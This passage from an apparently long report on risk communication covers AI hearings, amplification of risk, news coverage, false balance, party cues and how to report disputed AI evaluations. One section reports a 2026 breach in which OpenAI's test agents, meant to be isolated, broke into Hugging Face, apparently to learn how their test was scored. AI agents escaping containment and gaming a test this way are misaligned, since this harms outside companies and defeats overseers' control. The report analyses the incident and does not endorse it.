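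*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) describes an earlier field experiment that did vary what legislators received. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information. The researchers measured engagement through actions such as clicking on a link, which indicate whether a message caught a legislator's attention but not whether it was persuasive.

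### Testimony about AI

AI is now a regular subject of hearings. Within two weeks in 2026, the UN Security Council held a briefing on it (23 September), and the New York City Council (5 October) and the Australian parliament (6 October) held hearings. It is too early to say what these led to, but enough time has passed to see the effects of two older American cases.

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry. All three supported some regulation and disagreed mainly about who should control AI and how. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models. Marcus also wanted an agency, but with independent scientists involved so that companies could not shape the rules in their own favor. Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

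The senators spent little time on whether the danger was real. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, recalled Altman's earlier warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman replied that the industry could cause significant harm to the world, but he did not describe extinction. Marcus, a rival witness, had noticed a gap in the testimony that the senators had missed, much as King's evidence had helped the Cambridge councillors question Ptashne.

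That September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing, but Congress did not enact it. The hearing took place during the period when Pew recorded its one large rise in public concern. ChatGPT was also spreading in those months, and scientists issued several public warnings, so the timing doesn't show that the testimony contributed to the rise.

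Experts were more openly divided over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and exposed them to legal action if they didn't. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a letter with two other professors calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Researchers at Californian universities signed a letter against it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, another leading figure, argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and so discourage them from sharing any. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also opposed it.

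Legislators could not settle this dispute by counting the eminent people on each side. The two sides disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, whether developers should pay for harm caused by others, and how much open research was worth. Further tests of the models could not have answered the last two questions, which are about value and control.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and two other experts to advise on a replacement. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

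Expert advice helped shape SB 53, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge and Reeve. But it did so after the veto, when a small group had months to work on a less divisive question. The law left out much of what the two sides had fought over, and people could support its disclosure rules even if they disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe.

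## How news coverage, incidents and party cues sustain concern

Public concern about a risk often rises and falls with news coverage. It can last if new incidents keep bringing the subject back, and it can divide along party lines if political leaders take sides. Most of the evidence comes from studies of nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change. Research on AI consists mainly of polls and a few focus groups, so applying the older findings to AI is an inference.

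### How a small event can have large effects

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation it released probably killed nobody, but the accident led to stricter rules, less use of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain how an event that experts consider minor can have such large consequences, and why people pay so little attention to some serious hazards, such as indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

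Their framework has five steps:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or the publication of a worrying study.
2. Scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners select some facts about it, leave out others and add their own interpretation.
3. This information reaches people through the news media and through conversations with friends, neighbours and colleagues.
4. People interpret it with the help of mental shortcuts, their values and the views of their social group, and then decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
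5. Their reactions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulation or distrust of other technologies. People react to these effects too, so the process can repeat itself.

A response can shrink or grow at each step. The choice of which risks to emphasise can also begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on traces of the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and water, because the public was already anxious about contamination there. The agency knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of the chemical, but people heard about a cancer risk from food and water, not from the air.

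Secondary effects can reach people uninvolved in the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. An AI company could make the same mistake by welcoming a competitor's accident.

Kasperson and colleagues thought an event's effects depend partly on what people think it reveals about the hazard and those in charge of it. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm people much more if they conclude that nobody has the technology under control. The first two columns of the table use examples from Kasperson and colleagues, and the third adds similar events from AI.

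| Event | What people may conclude | Similar event in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risk | An Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm |
| Waste spreads beyond its site | The managers are not in control | OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test |
| Scientists dispute a study | The experts don't understand the hazard | Experts argued over Claude Mythos Preview |

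On this account, a disputed evaluation can increase concern even when critics argue that the risk is small. Kasperson and colleagues expected this mainly where people already feared the hazard. The students in Cameron's study, who had less reason for fear, responded to disagreement about temperatures by relying more on their own earlier forecasts.

Conversation can change a message as much as news coverage does. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a hazard and had them pass it along a chain. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially for subjects that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct this. If talk about AI works the same way, a careful report may have little influence on someone who hears about it through several other people.

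### Explanation after the fact

The framework's main weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. A strong public reaction to an event counts as amplification and indifference counts as attenuation, so the framework would be useful for prediction only if it could be used to tell beforehand which will happen. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether a theory built on it would ever predict specific public reactions. A study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), concluded that the framework would need new concepts before it could predict them.

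Another objection is to the word "amplification", which suggests that there is a true level of risk for the public to exaggerate. James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the framework means that the risk gets louder or larger. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a single true risk that society distorts, but they also began with events that experts had judged to be minor. A similar starting point is hard to find for AI, because well-informed groups have put the chance of catastrophe at both 0.12% and 20%. Describing public concern as amplified therefore means siding with the lower figure.

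### Whether more coverage means more opposition

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur suggested that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of coverage it gets, even if the coverage is balanced or favourable, and falls when the coverage declines. This may be because people who see a long argument about whether something is safe decide not to take the chance.

Mazur's evidence was indirect. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, explains that Mazur compared the amount of coverage with signs of public reaction, such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters in a given year. These rose together, but a large demonstration is itself news, so opposition may have produced some of the coverage. Gutteling directly compared media content with public reactions to biotechnology, and the data did not support Mazur's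 hypothesis.

Genetically modified food in Britain provides better evidence that concern follows news coverage. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) measured people's attitudes before, during and after a burst of alarming reports in spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell afterwards. Perceived benefits also fell but did not recover, while trust in regulators did not change. Because the reports were mostly negative, the study can't show that the amount of coverage matters regardless of its content.

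Coverage can also change independently of the danger. O'Donnell and Rice cite research in which coverage of pollution and public concern about it both rose while measured pollution fell. Mazur (2009), in *American Generation of Environmental Warnings*, found that reporting on bird flu and global warming rose and fell at nearly the same time in five countries. A burst of activity in Washington in October 2005 led to major international concern about bird flu, though the threat had not necessarily become worse that month.

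The AI polls fit Mazur's hypothesis only in part. Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and constantly in the news, and has barely moved since. Mazur would predict this if coverage stayed about as high, but his hypothesis fails if coverage grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026. General pessimism in Annenberg's panel did not measurably rise either, despite the publicity about Mythos Preview. A proper test would need a monthly count of AI stories and a poll question that stays the same.

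### How attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem rises and then declines. For some time, only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. As they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, many get discouraged or bored. Another problem then replaces it in the news. The agencies and laws created during the alarm usually remain, and interest can return from time to time.

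Downs and Mazur both expect concern to fall eventually, but for different reasons. In Mazur's account, people worry less because they hear less about the issue. Downs expects people to lose interest because they have learned how much a solution would demand, and editors to reduce coverage when they notice the audience has lost interest. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by checking whether coverage or concern falls first.

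Public concern about climate change went through a similar cycle. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the American drought of summer 1988. As worry about the drought faded, people became less receptive to the warnings. Public interest rose and fell without a matching change in the strength of the scientists' evidence.

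Political interest can continue after public interest falls. NASW's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, an article on a study of climate coverage, suggests that politicians may be the most important audience for news stories, since coverage seemed to influence them more than it influenced the public. Campaigners can also start a new cycle. *No Fracking Way!*, by Vasi, Walker and colleagues, traced how the documentary *Gasland* changed public debate about extracting gas by hydraulic fracturing and helped local opponents organise.

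Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it met three conditions. Most people don't suffer from it directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and it doesn't stay exciting to an audience. The catastrophic risks of AI meet the first two conditions for now, but they may not meet the third, because dramatic stories about AI keep appearing. Other AI issues may not even meet the first. People who live beside a new data centre or have lost a job to AI don't need news stories to stay concerned.

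### One expert from each side

False balance is coverage that gives two sides equal room when expert opinion is not evenly split. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether also reporting how many experts are on each side is enough to remedy it.

He first ran three online experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films, by 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made sure they read it.

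Koehler then used a real panel of American economists. Each of about 400 participants saw the panel's answers to one of four statements. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, shows the chance that two economists picked at random gave the same answer.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
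| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. They knew how Koehler had chosen the comments, and they could see the percentages on the same screen. Even so, they perceived less agreement among the economists about the carbon tax and taxi fares than participants who saw only the percentages. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two questions that divided the economists.

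The result was clearer on some of Koehler's measures of agreement than on others. The comments had a statistically significant effect when participants estimated the chance that two economists would agree, but not when they estimated how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. He also chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, so the experiments don't show what happens when the audience has already taken a side.

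One likely explanation is that people don't allow enough for how a comment was selected. A journalist who looks for a dissenter will find one whether 2% or 40% of experts dissent, so finding one is almost no evidence of how common dissent is. Interested parties can make dissenters easier to find. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, models a contest in which rival groups pay for advocates with credentials to represent them in the press.

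### What balance means for AI

Koehler's method requires knowing how opinion is distributed, which is often unknown for AI. The *Consensus Handbook*, a guide to communicating climate science, reports that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public's average guess is about 67%. It calls this difference the consensus gap. Nobody can calculate a similar gap for AI catastrophe, because there is no agreed figure to compare the public's guess with.

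People disagree about who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe, since many machine-learning researchers have never studied catastrophic risk and many safety specialists chose the field because they were worried. The experts also don't divide clearly into two sides. A journalist could quote a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% as either the optimist or the pessimist.

Giving two sides equal room is therefore reasonable for some AI questions and misleading for others. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction, and Koehler's results for divided questions suggest that quoting both sides does little harm there. But an article that quotes one confident optimist and one confident pessimist leaves out everyone who is unsure, and 27% to 35% of the economists were unsure about the divided questions. Narrower claims may have much stronger support. For example, by June 2026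 Epoch AI had good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws. An article that gave equal room to someone who simply denied this would have made the evidence look weaker than it was.

Journalists can also make the opposite mistake and overstate agreement among experts. A headline such as "experts warn" can make a few worried specialists seem to speak for their whole field. Koehler did not test this, and research on false balance has focused more on coverage that hides a consensus than on coverage that invents one.

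### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents appeal to people tired of conflicting forecasts because an incident has clearly happened. The most important AI incident so far was the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents were probably responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another and the outside world.

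On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the breach. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. That makes the incident less like a machine uprising, but it may not reassure anyone, because an attempt to do well on a test caused real harm.

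The breach had effects well beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training programme for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, so the breach was probably not the only reason for these steps.

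Before the breach, a sceptic could point out that the AI Security Institute had tested models on simulated networks without active defenders. The breach settled that argument, because AI agents broke into a real company without being asked to. But a single incident can't show how often such breaches happen, or whether a more careful developer would have prevented this one. It also provides little evidence about extinction risk, since even a clear answer to one of the Forecasting Research Institute's best cruxes would have closed only a small part of the gap between its two groups.

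Most participants in the focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August had not heard about the breach, so they could not have been reacting to it.

### Focus groups before and after the breach

In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how much they agree with a message as they listen to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July, and the second was on 13 and 20 August.

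In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Engagious reports that this made a large difference and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Many were horrified, and some compared the breach to *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

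This would fit Ungar's finding about the drought of 1988, but the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small and don't represent the public, and Engagious gives no scores to show how large the change was. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked better, and the new script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for regulation, so it had reason to welcome a positive result.

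Participants in its first round supported all six of the policies Engagious described, including mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The breach can't explain this support. Conservatives remained suspicious of "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures. An incident may therefore raise concern more than it raises policy support, which was already high.

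### Values and expertise

When people hear about a risk through politics, they also learn which side they are expected to be on. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, a tendency he calls cultural cognition. According to this theory, people's values influence whom they recognise as an expert, as well as whom they trust.

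Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* with about 1,500 American adults. Participants read about an invented scientist with a doctorate and a post at a leading university, then rated whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The researchers varied only what he had written. On climate change, for example, he called the danger well established in the passage shown to some participants and the evidence unsettled in the passage shown to others.

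People with egalitarian and community-minded values mostly accepted a scientist as an expert when he described climate change as dangerous. People with hierarchical and individualist values were more than 70 percentage points less likely to do so. When he doubted the danger, they were more than 50 points more likely to accept him than the first group was. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed handguns. Neither group's views were consistently closer to the official scientific reports.

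This can produce two imaginary consensuses. Suppose that six of ten scientists consider a technology dangerous and four don't, and that listeners accept as real experts 90% of the scientists who share their view and 30% of the others. A worried listener then counts 5.4 experts who see a danger and 1.2 who don't, so 82% of the accepted experts agree with the listener. A sceptical listener counts 3.6 who see no danger and 1.8 who do, so 67% agree. These numbers are invented, but listeners will overestimate agreement with their own view whenever they accept like-minded scientists more readily than others.

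Doubting an expert who reaches a surprising conclusion can be rational. Someone with good reasons to believe that the Earth is round should think less of a geographer who says it is flat. But two groups that start with different views can both reason this way and never converge, even if they hear from the same people.

It is unclear which side of Kahan's divide would be more concerned about AI. Distrust of large companies is common on the left, while fears about children, human dignity and China appeal to many people on the right. The hierarchical and individualist people in Kahan's research often resist warnings about industry because such warnings lead to regulation, but some warnings about AI come from the industry's own leaders.

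### Cues from political leaders

Many people have no settled opinion about a policy until someone they follow takes a position. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one. On average, the Republicans moved towards the position they were told was his. Those who knew least about politics and those who identified most strongly with the party were especially likely to follow him.

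Trump gave his supporters mixed cues in September 2026, when he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and then signed a safety accord with the companies two weeks later. Barber and Pope's result suggests he could have moved Republicans in either direction. But they measured support for policies, not estimates of risk, so a Republican might follow Trump in opposing a law and remain as worried about AI as before.

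Leaders can also influence people who dislike them. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that American news stories about climate change quoted Democratic politicians more than Republican ones, and that Republicans became more sceptical after Democratic messages about climate change became more common. If the same happens with AI, Democratic leaders who campaign against AI risk could increase concern in their own party while reducing it among Republicans, even if Republican leaders say nothing.

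Incidents may not change the minds of people who have already taken a side. *Controversy and Politics* cites Mazur's finding that few supporters of nuclear power became opponents after Three Mile Island. Over the years, people changed their reasons more often than their positions. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects something similar for AI, with movements forming around rival ideas of what AI is and provoking countermovements. He argues this from theory and historical analogy, without new data.

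### Whether AI will follow climate change

Climate change became a party issue gradually. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats believed this, compared with about four in ten Republicans (Dunlap and McCright, *A Widening Gap*, 2008). The scientific evidence grew stronger during those years. In *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change* (2016), Bolsen and Druckman noted that the public was starkly divided by party more than a decade after scientists reached a consensus.

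Political leaders seem to have contributed a lot to this. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern followed politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy. News coverage also affected concern, but it largely reflected what politicians were doing. Extreme weather had no measurable effect. This differs from Ungar's account of 1988, possibly because that year's drought came before the parties had taken clear sides.

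AI today looks more like climate change did before that division than after it. The gap between the parties is still small on some questions, and majorities in both want more regulation. Elected Republicans also disagree with each other. Hawley has investigated OpenAI, while Trump has rejected most calls for restraint. The heads of several AI companies have also warned about their own products, whereas oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science.

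Four kinds of evidence would suggest that AI was nevertheless following the same course:

- The gap between the parties keeps widening on a question whose wording stays the same, and a panel shows the same people's answers moving apart.
- The gap is widest among people who know the most about science. Kahan and other colleagues found this for climate change in 2012, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the division.
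- Democrats and Republicans give different answers when a pollster asks what most AI researchers believe.
- Concern changes after speeches by party leaders but not after incidents or new test results.

A pollster who already has a panel in place can use the next serious AI incident to test whether people's reactions depend on their party. If Democrats and Republicans who hear about the incident both become more worried, AI is still where climate change was in 1988, before opinion split along party lines. If only Democrats do, the parties have probably begun to shape how their supporters interpret incidents.

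## How to report a disputed evaluation to the public and to officials

A report on a disputed AI risk evaluation should give the best estimate with a numerical range, explain why experts disagree and say which decisions depend on the answer. Stating uncertainty this way seems to reduce trust only slightly at first, and it protects trust if the estimate later proves wrong. The evidence comes from experiments on subjects such as unemployment, vaccines and climate change, so it supports these recommendations for AI only indirectly.

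### What a range does to trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, tested this with invented news stories about environmental health risks, some of which gave a range of estimates. The range made the agency look honest to some readers and incompetent to others. Readers' general attitudes to risk seemed to matter more than how the story presented the uncertainty. Johnson and Slovic also found that people considered a one-in-a-million risk less believable than a one-in-a-thousand risk, so readers may doubt a very low estimate whether or not it comes with a range.

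A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes Johnson's later re-analysis of this research. Between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ranges with verbal hedges in four much larger online experiments, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that about 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Instead of a range, a third group read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effects across all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving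 the figure alone.

| Measure | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The comparison was not quite fair, because the wording "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of 1% or 30%. The results are evidence against vague hedges, but not against explaining uncertainty in words. Single words such as "estimated" had the opposite problem, because readers didn't notice that they expressed any uncertainty.

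Even a very wide range doesn't necessarily lower trust. In the third experiment, participants who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range. Trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation when the range was given without the central figure or written as "±99,000". The researchers then tested a range in a real BBC News article about unemployment and found no measurable loss of trust among the 1,531 readers who answered their questions.

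All these figures described things that had already happened. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study of a forecast, in which people who read an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists if it came as a range. A model's score on a hacking test resembles the unemployment figures, while the probability of extinction by 2100 is a forecast, so giving a range may reduce trust more for the extinction estimate than for the test score.

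Prior beliefs may matter too. In the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, on immigration, participants' attitudes to the topic did not change how they reacted to the range. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people lose trust when a source expresses doubt about evidence that supports what they already think. If they are right, a hedged warning about AI might lose the most trust among people who are already worried.

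### Uncertain numbers and divided experts

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They reviewed 48 publications containing 68 experiments and sorted the uncertainty into four types:

- Technical uncertainty is a range, a margin of error or a probability.
- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge.
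- Scientific uncertainty is the chance that future research will overturn what scientists now think.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement between experts or between studies.

Most of the negative effects, such as lower belief or credibility, came from experiments on consensus uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice report no positive effects from consensus uncertainty and no negative effects from technical uncertainty.

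Their own table records an exception to each rule. Ranges lowered opinions of the agency's expertise among Johnson and Slovic's readers, and disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science in an experiment on electromagnetic fields. A newer analysis also makes the contrast look weaker. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that technical uncertainty and disagreement had similar small negative effects on attitudes (−0.15 and −0.12 standard deviations) and that neither affected credibility.

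*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies, 23 found no effect. Most of the experiments used invented communicators, so a real AI company that most people already distrust might get a different reaction.

In this research, a "negative" effect usually means that people believed the message less. But people should usually become less sure of a claim when they learn that experts disagree about it, and a report that prevented this would be misleading. Evaluators should also avoid exaggerating a disagreement. If everyone involved accepts that a result lies between 5 and 40 hours, the report should give that range instead of quoting one person who says 5 and another who says 40.

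### What readers understand by "likely"

Experts often express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors a fixed scale in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at an American university to read sentences from an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought its authors could have meant. The table covers the 67 participants who could open the official scale at any time.

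| Phrase | Official meaning | Reader's range was entirely within the official one | Reader's range was entirely outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 6% | 27% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 16% | 13% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 24% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 8% | 52% |

Readers consistently interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. The sentences may have caused some of the confusion, because three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not". But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found the same pattern. Putting the numbers beside the words every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning and reduced the differences between languages.

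This kind of misreading would make people worry too much about improbable disasters and too little about probable ones. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR cited its previous finding that developing similar models a little further was "unlikely" to create certain serious risks. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean a one in three chance, and another a one in a thousand chance.

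A verbal scale can also hide a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's two estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, would become "exceptionally unlikely" and "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, which makes them sound only slightly different. Reports on AI risk should therefore give the number as well as the word, and for rare events the number matters more.

### Calm, early warning, agreement and full disclosure

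People who have to announce a disputed result tend to favour one of these four approaches, and each has some merit.

Those who want to avoid alarm can point out that fear is unpleasant, that most feared disasters don't happen, and that doubt can discourage useful precautions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in which participants who learned how uncertain the evidence was became less likely to say they would wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. That was a reasonable response to weak evidence, and it is a problem only if the aim is to persuade people rather than inform them. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) found that balanced messages, which inform without trying to persuade, did not undermine trust. Reassuring the public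 also fails badly when the danger is real, as it did with British beef.

An institute may want to warn early because proof may arrive too late to be useful, particularly if the harm is permanent. But the harm will usually not follow an early warning. If an institute warns about every model with at least a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, and most are near that threshold, about 19 warnings in 20 will look like mistakes. The institute can protect itself by stating the probability in each warning. If nothing happens, "we think there is a 5% chance of this" is still a reasonable statement, unlike "this model is dangerous".

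Reporting what experts agree on stops a loud argument from hiding well-supported facts. But experts may agree only because they have left out the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. The report said so, but people repeated the range without the explanation, and a coastal planner who used it would have ignored the most worrying part of the problem.

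Full disclosure avoids this, and officials need it to question the experts properly. But it is too much for most readers, who may respond to a long list of objections as Cameron's students did, by falling back on what they already thought.

A report on a disputed evaluation should start with what the evidence establishes, because many people will read no further. It should then say how large the remaining disagreement is and what causes it, and disclose any severe possibility that the agreed figures leave out. The writer should let the evidence determine whether readers are calmed or alarmed.

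### When interested parties exploit doubt

Critics of disclosure can point to the tobacco industry. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how cigarette companies, and later opponents of environmental rules, used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. One tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Some of the uncertainties were real, but the cigarette companies deceived people by suggesting that if scientists didn't know everything about smoking and cancer, they didn't know that smoking caused it.

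Something similar could happen with AI. If a tester announces that a model's score is unreliable, a company can tell legislators that there is no reliable evidence of danger. That would be true but misleading, because a failed measurement is no evidence of safety either. A company or campaigner can also make a model sound powerful by quoting the highest figure without its caveats. To prevent such misuse, testers should say what the doubt does not affect, in the same sentence if possible: "We could not measure this model's ability, so we cannot rule out that it is much greater than earlier models'."

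Another defence is inoculation, or warning people about a misleading tactic before they encounter it. Gustafson and Rice list two climate experiments, with 714 and 2,167 people, in which messages about scientific disagreement made scientists seem less certain, but inoculation could eliminate the effect. Inoculation is harder to apply to AI because climate scientists had a documented consensus to protect, while experts on AI catastrophe have none. A company could also use such a warning to discredit honest critics of its tests.

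Hiding doubt can also damage trust when the doubt comes out. In Batteux and colleagues' trial of vaccine announcements, some participants heard a government representative state confidently that a vaccine was 60% effective. Others heard the representative give a range of 50% to 70%, explain that the data did not allow a more precise figure and admit that there might be things nobody knew yet. The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. When they learned that the figure was nearer to 40%, trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident announcement.

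The cautious announcement was also wrong, because the new figure of 40% fell outside its range, but it did less damage. Batteux and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are told about uncertainty are more prepared for the information to change.

Another experiment tested a statement more like a claim that an AI model is safe. In *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues), 800 people read an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with heart muscle inflammation. When the evidence changed, people lost less trust if the authority had expressed uncertainty.

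Any benefit from hiding doubt about an AI evaluation depends on nobody discovering it, which is unsafe to assume because several groups often test the same model and publish within weeks of one another. Once the doubt comes out, people who want to exploit it can also point to the concealment.

### Finding out what people need to know

Experts who write for the public often guess what their readers don't understand. The mental-models method replaces the guess with interviews. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set it out in *Risk Communication* (2002):

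1. Experts draw a diagram of what causes the risk and what can reduce it.
2. Researchers interview a small number of lay people, starting with very open questions such as "Tell me about radon", and compare the answers with the diagram.
3. They survey a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
4. They write a message that fills the important gaps and corrects the mistakes that would lead to bad decisions.
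5. They test drafts on readers and revise them.

Radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, decays within days, so better ventilation solves most of the problem. But in interviews, some people thought that it contaminated a house permanently. A leaflet that gave only the risk of cancer would have left them frightened and convinced that they could do nothing.

Few interviews are needed. If 10% of the public hold a mistaken belief and everyone who holds it mentions it, it has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of coming up in at least one of 25 interviews. A belief held by 2% has only about a 40% chance, but missing it matters less because few readers need the correction.

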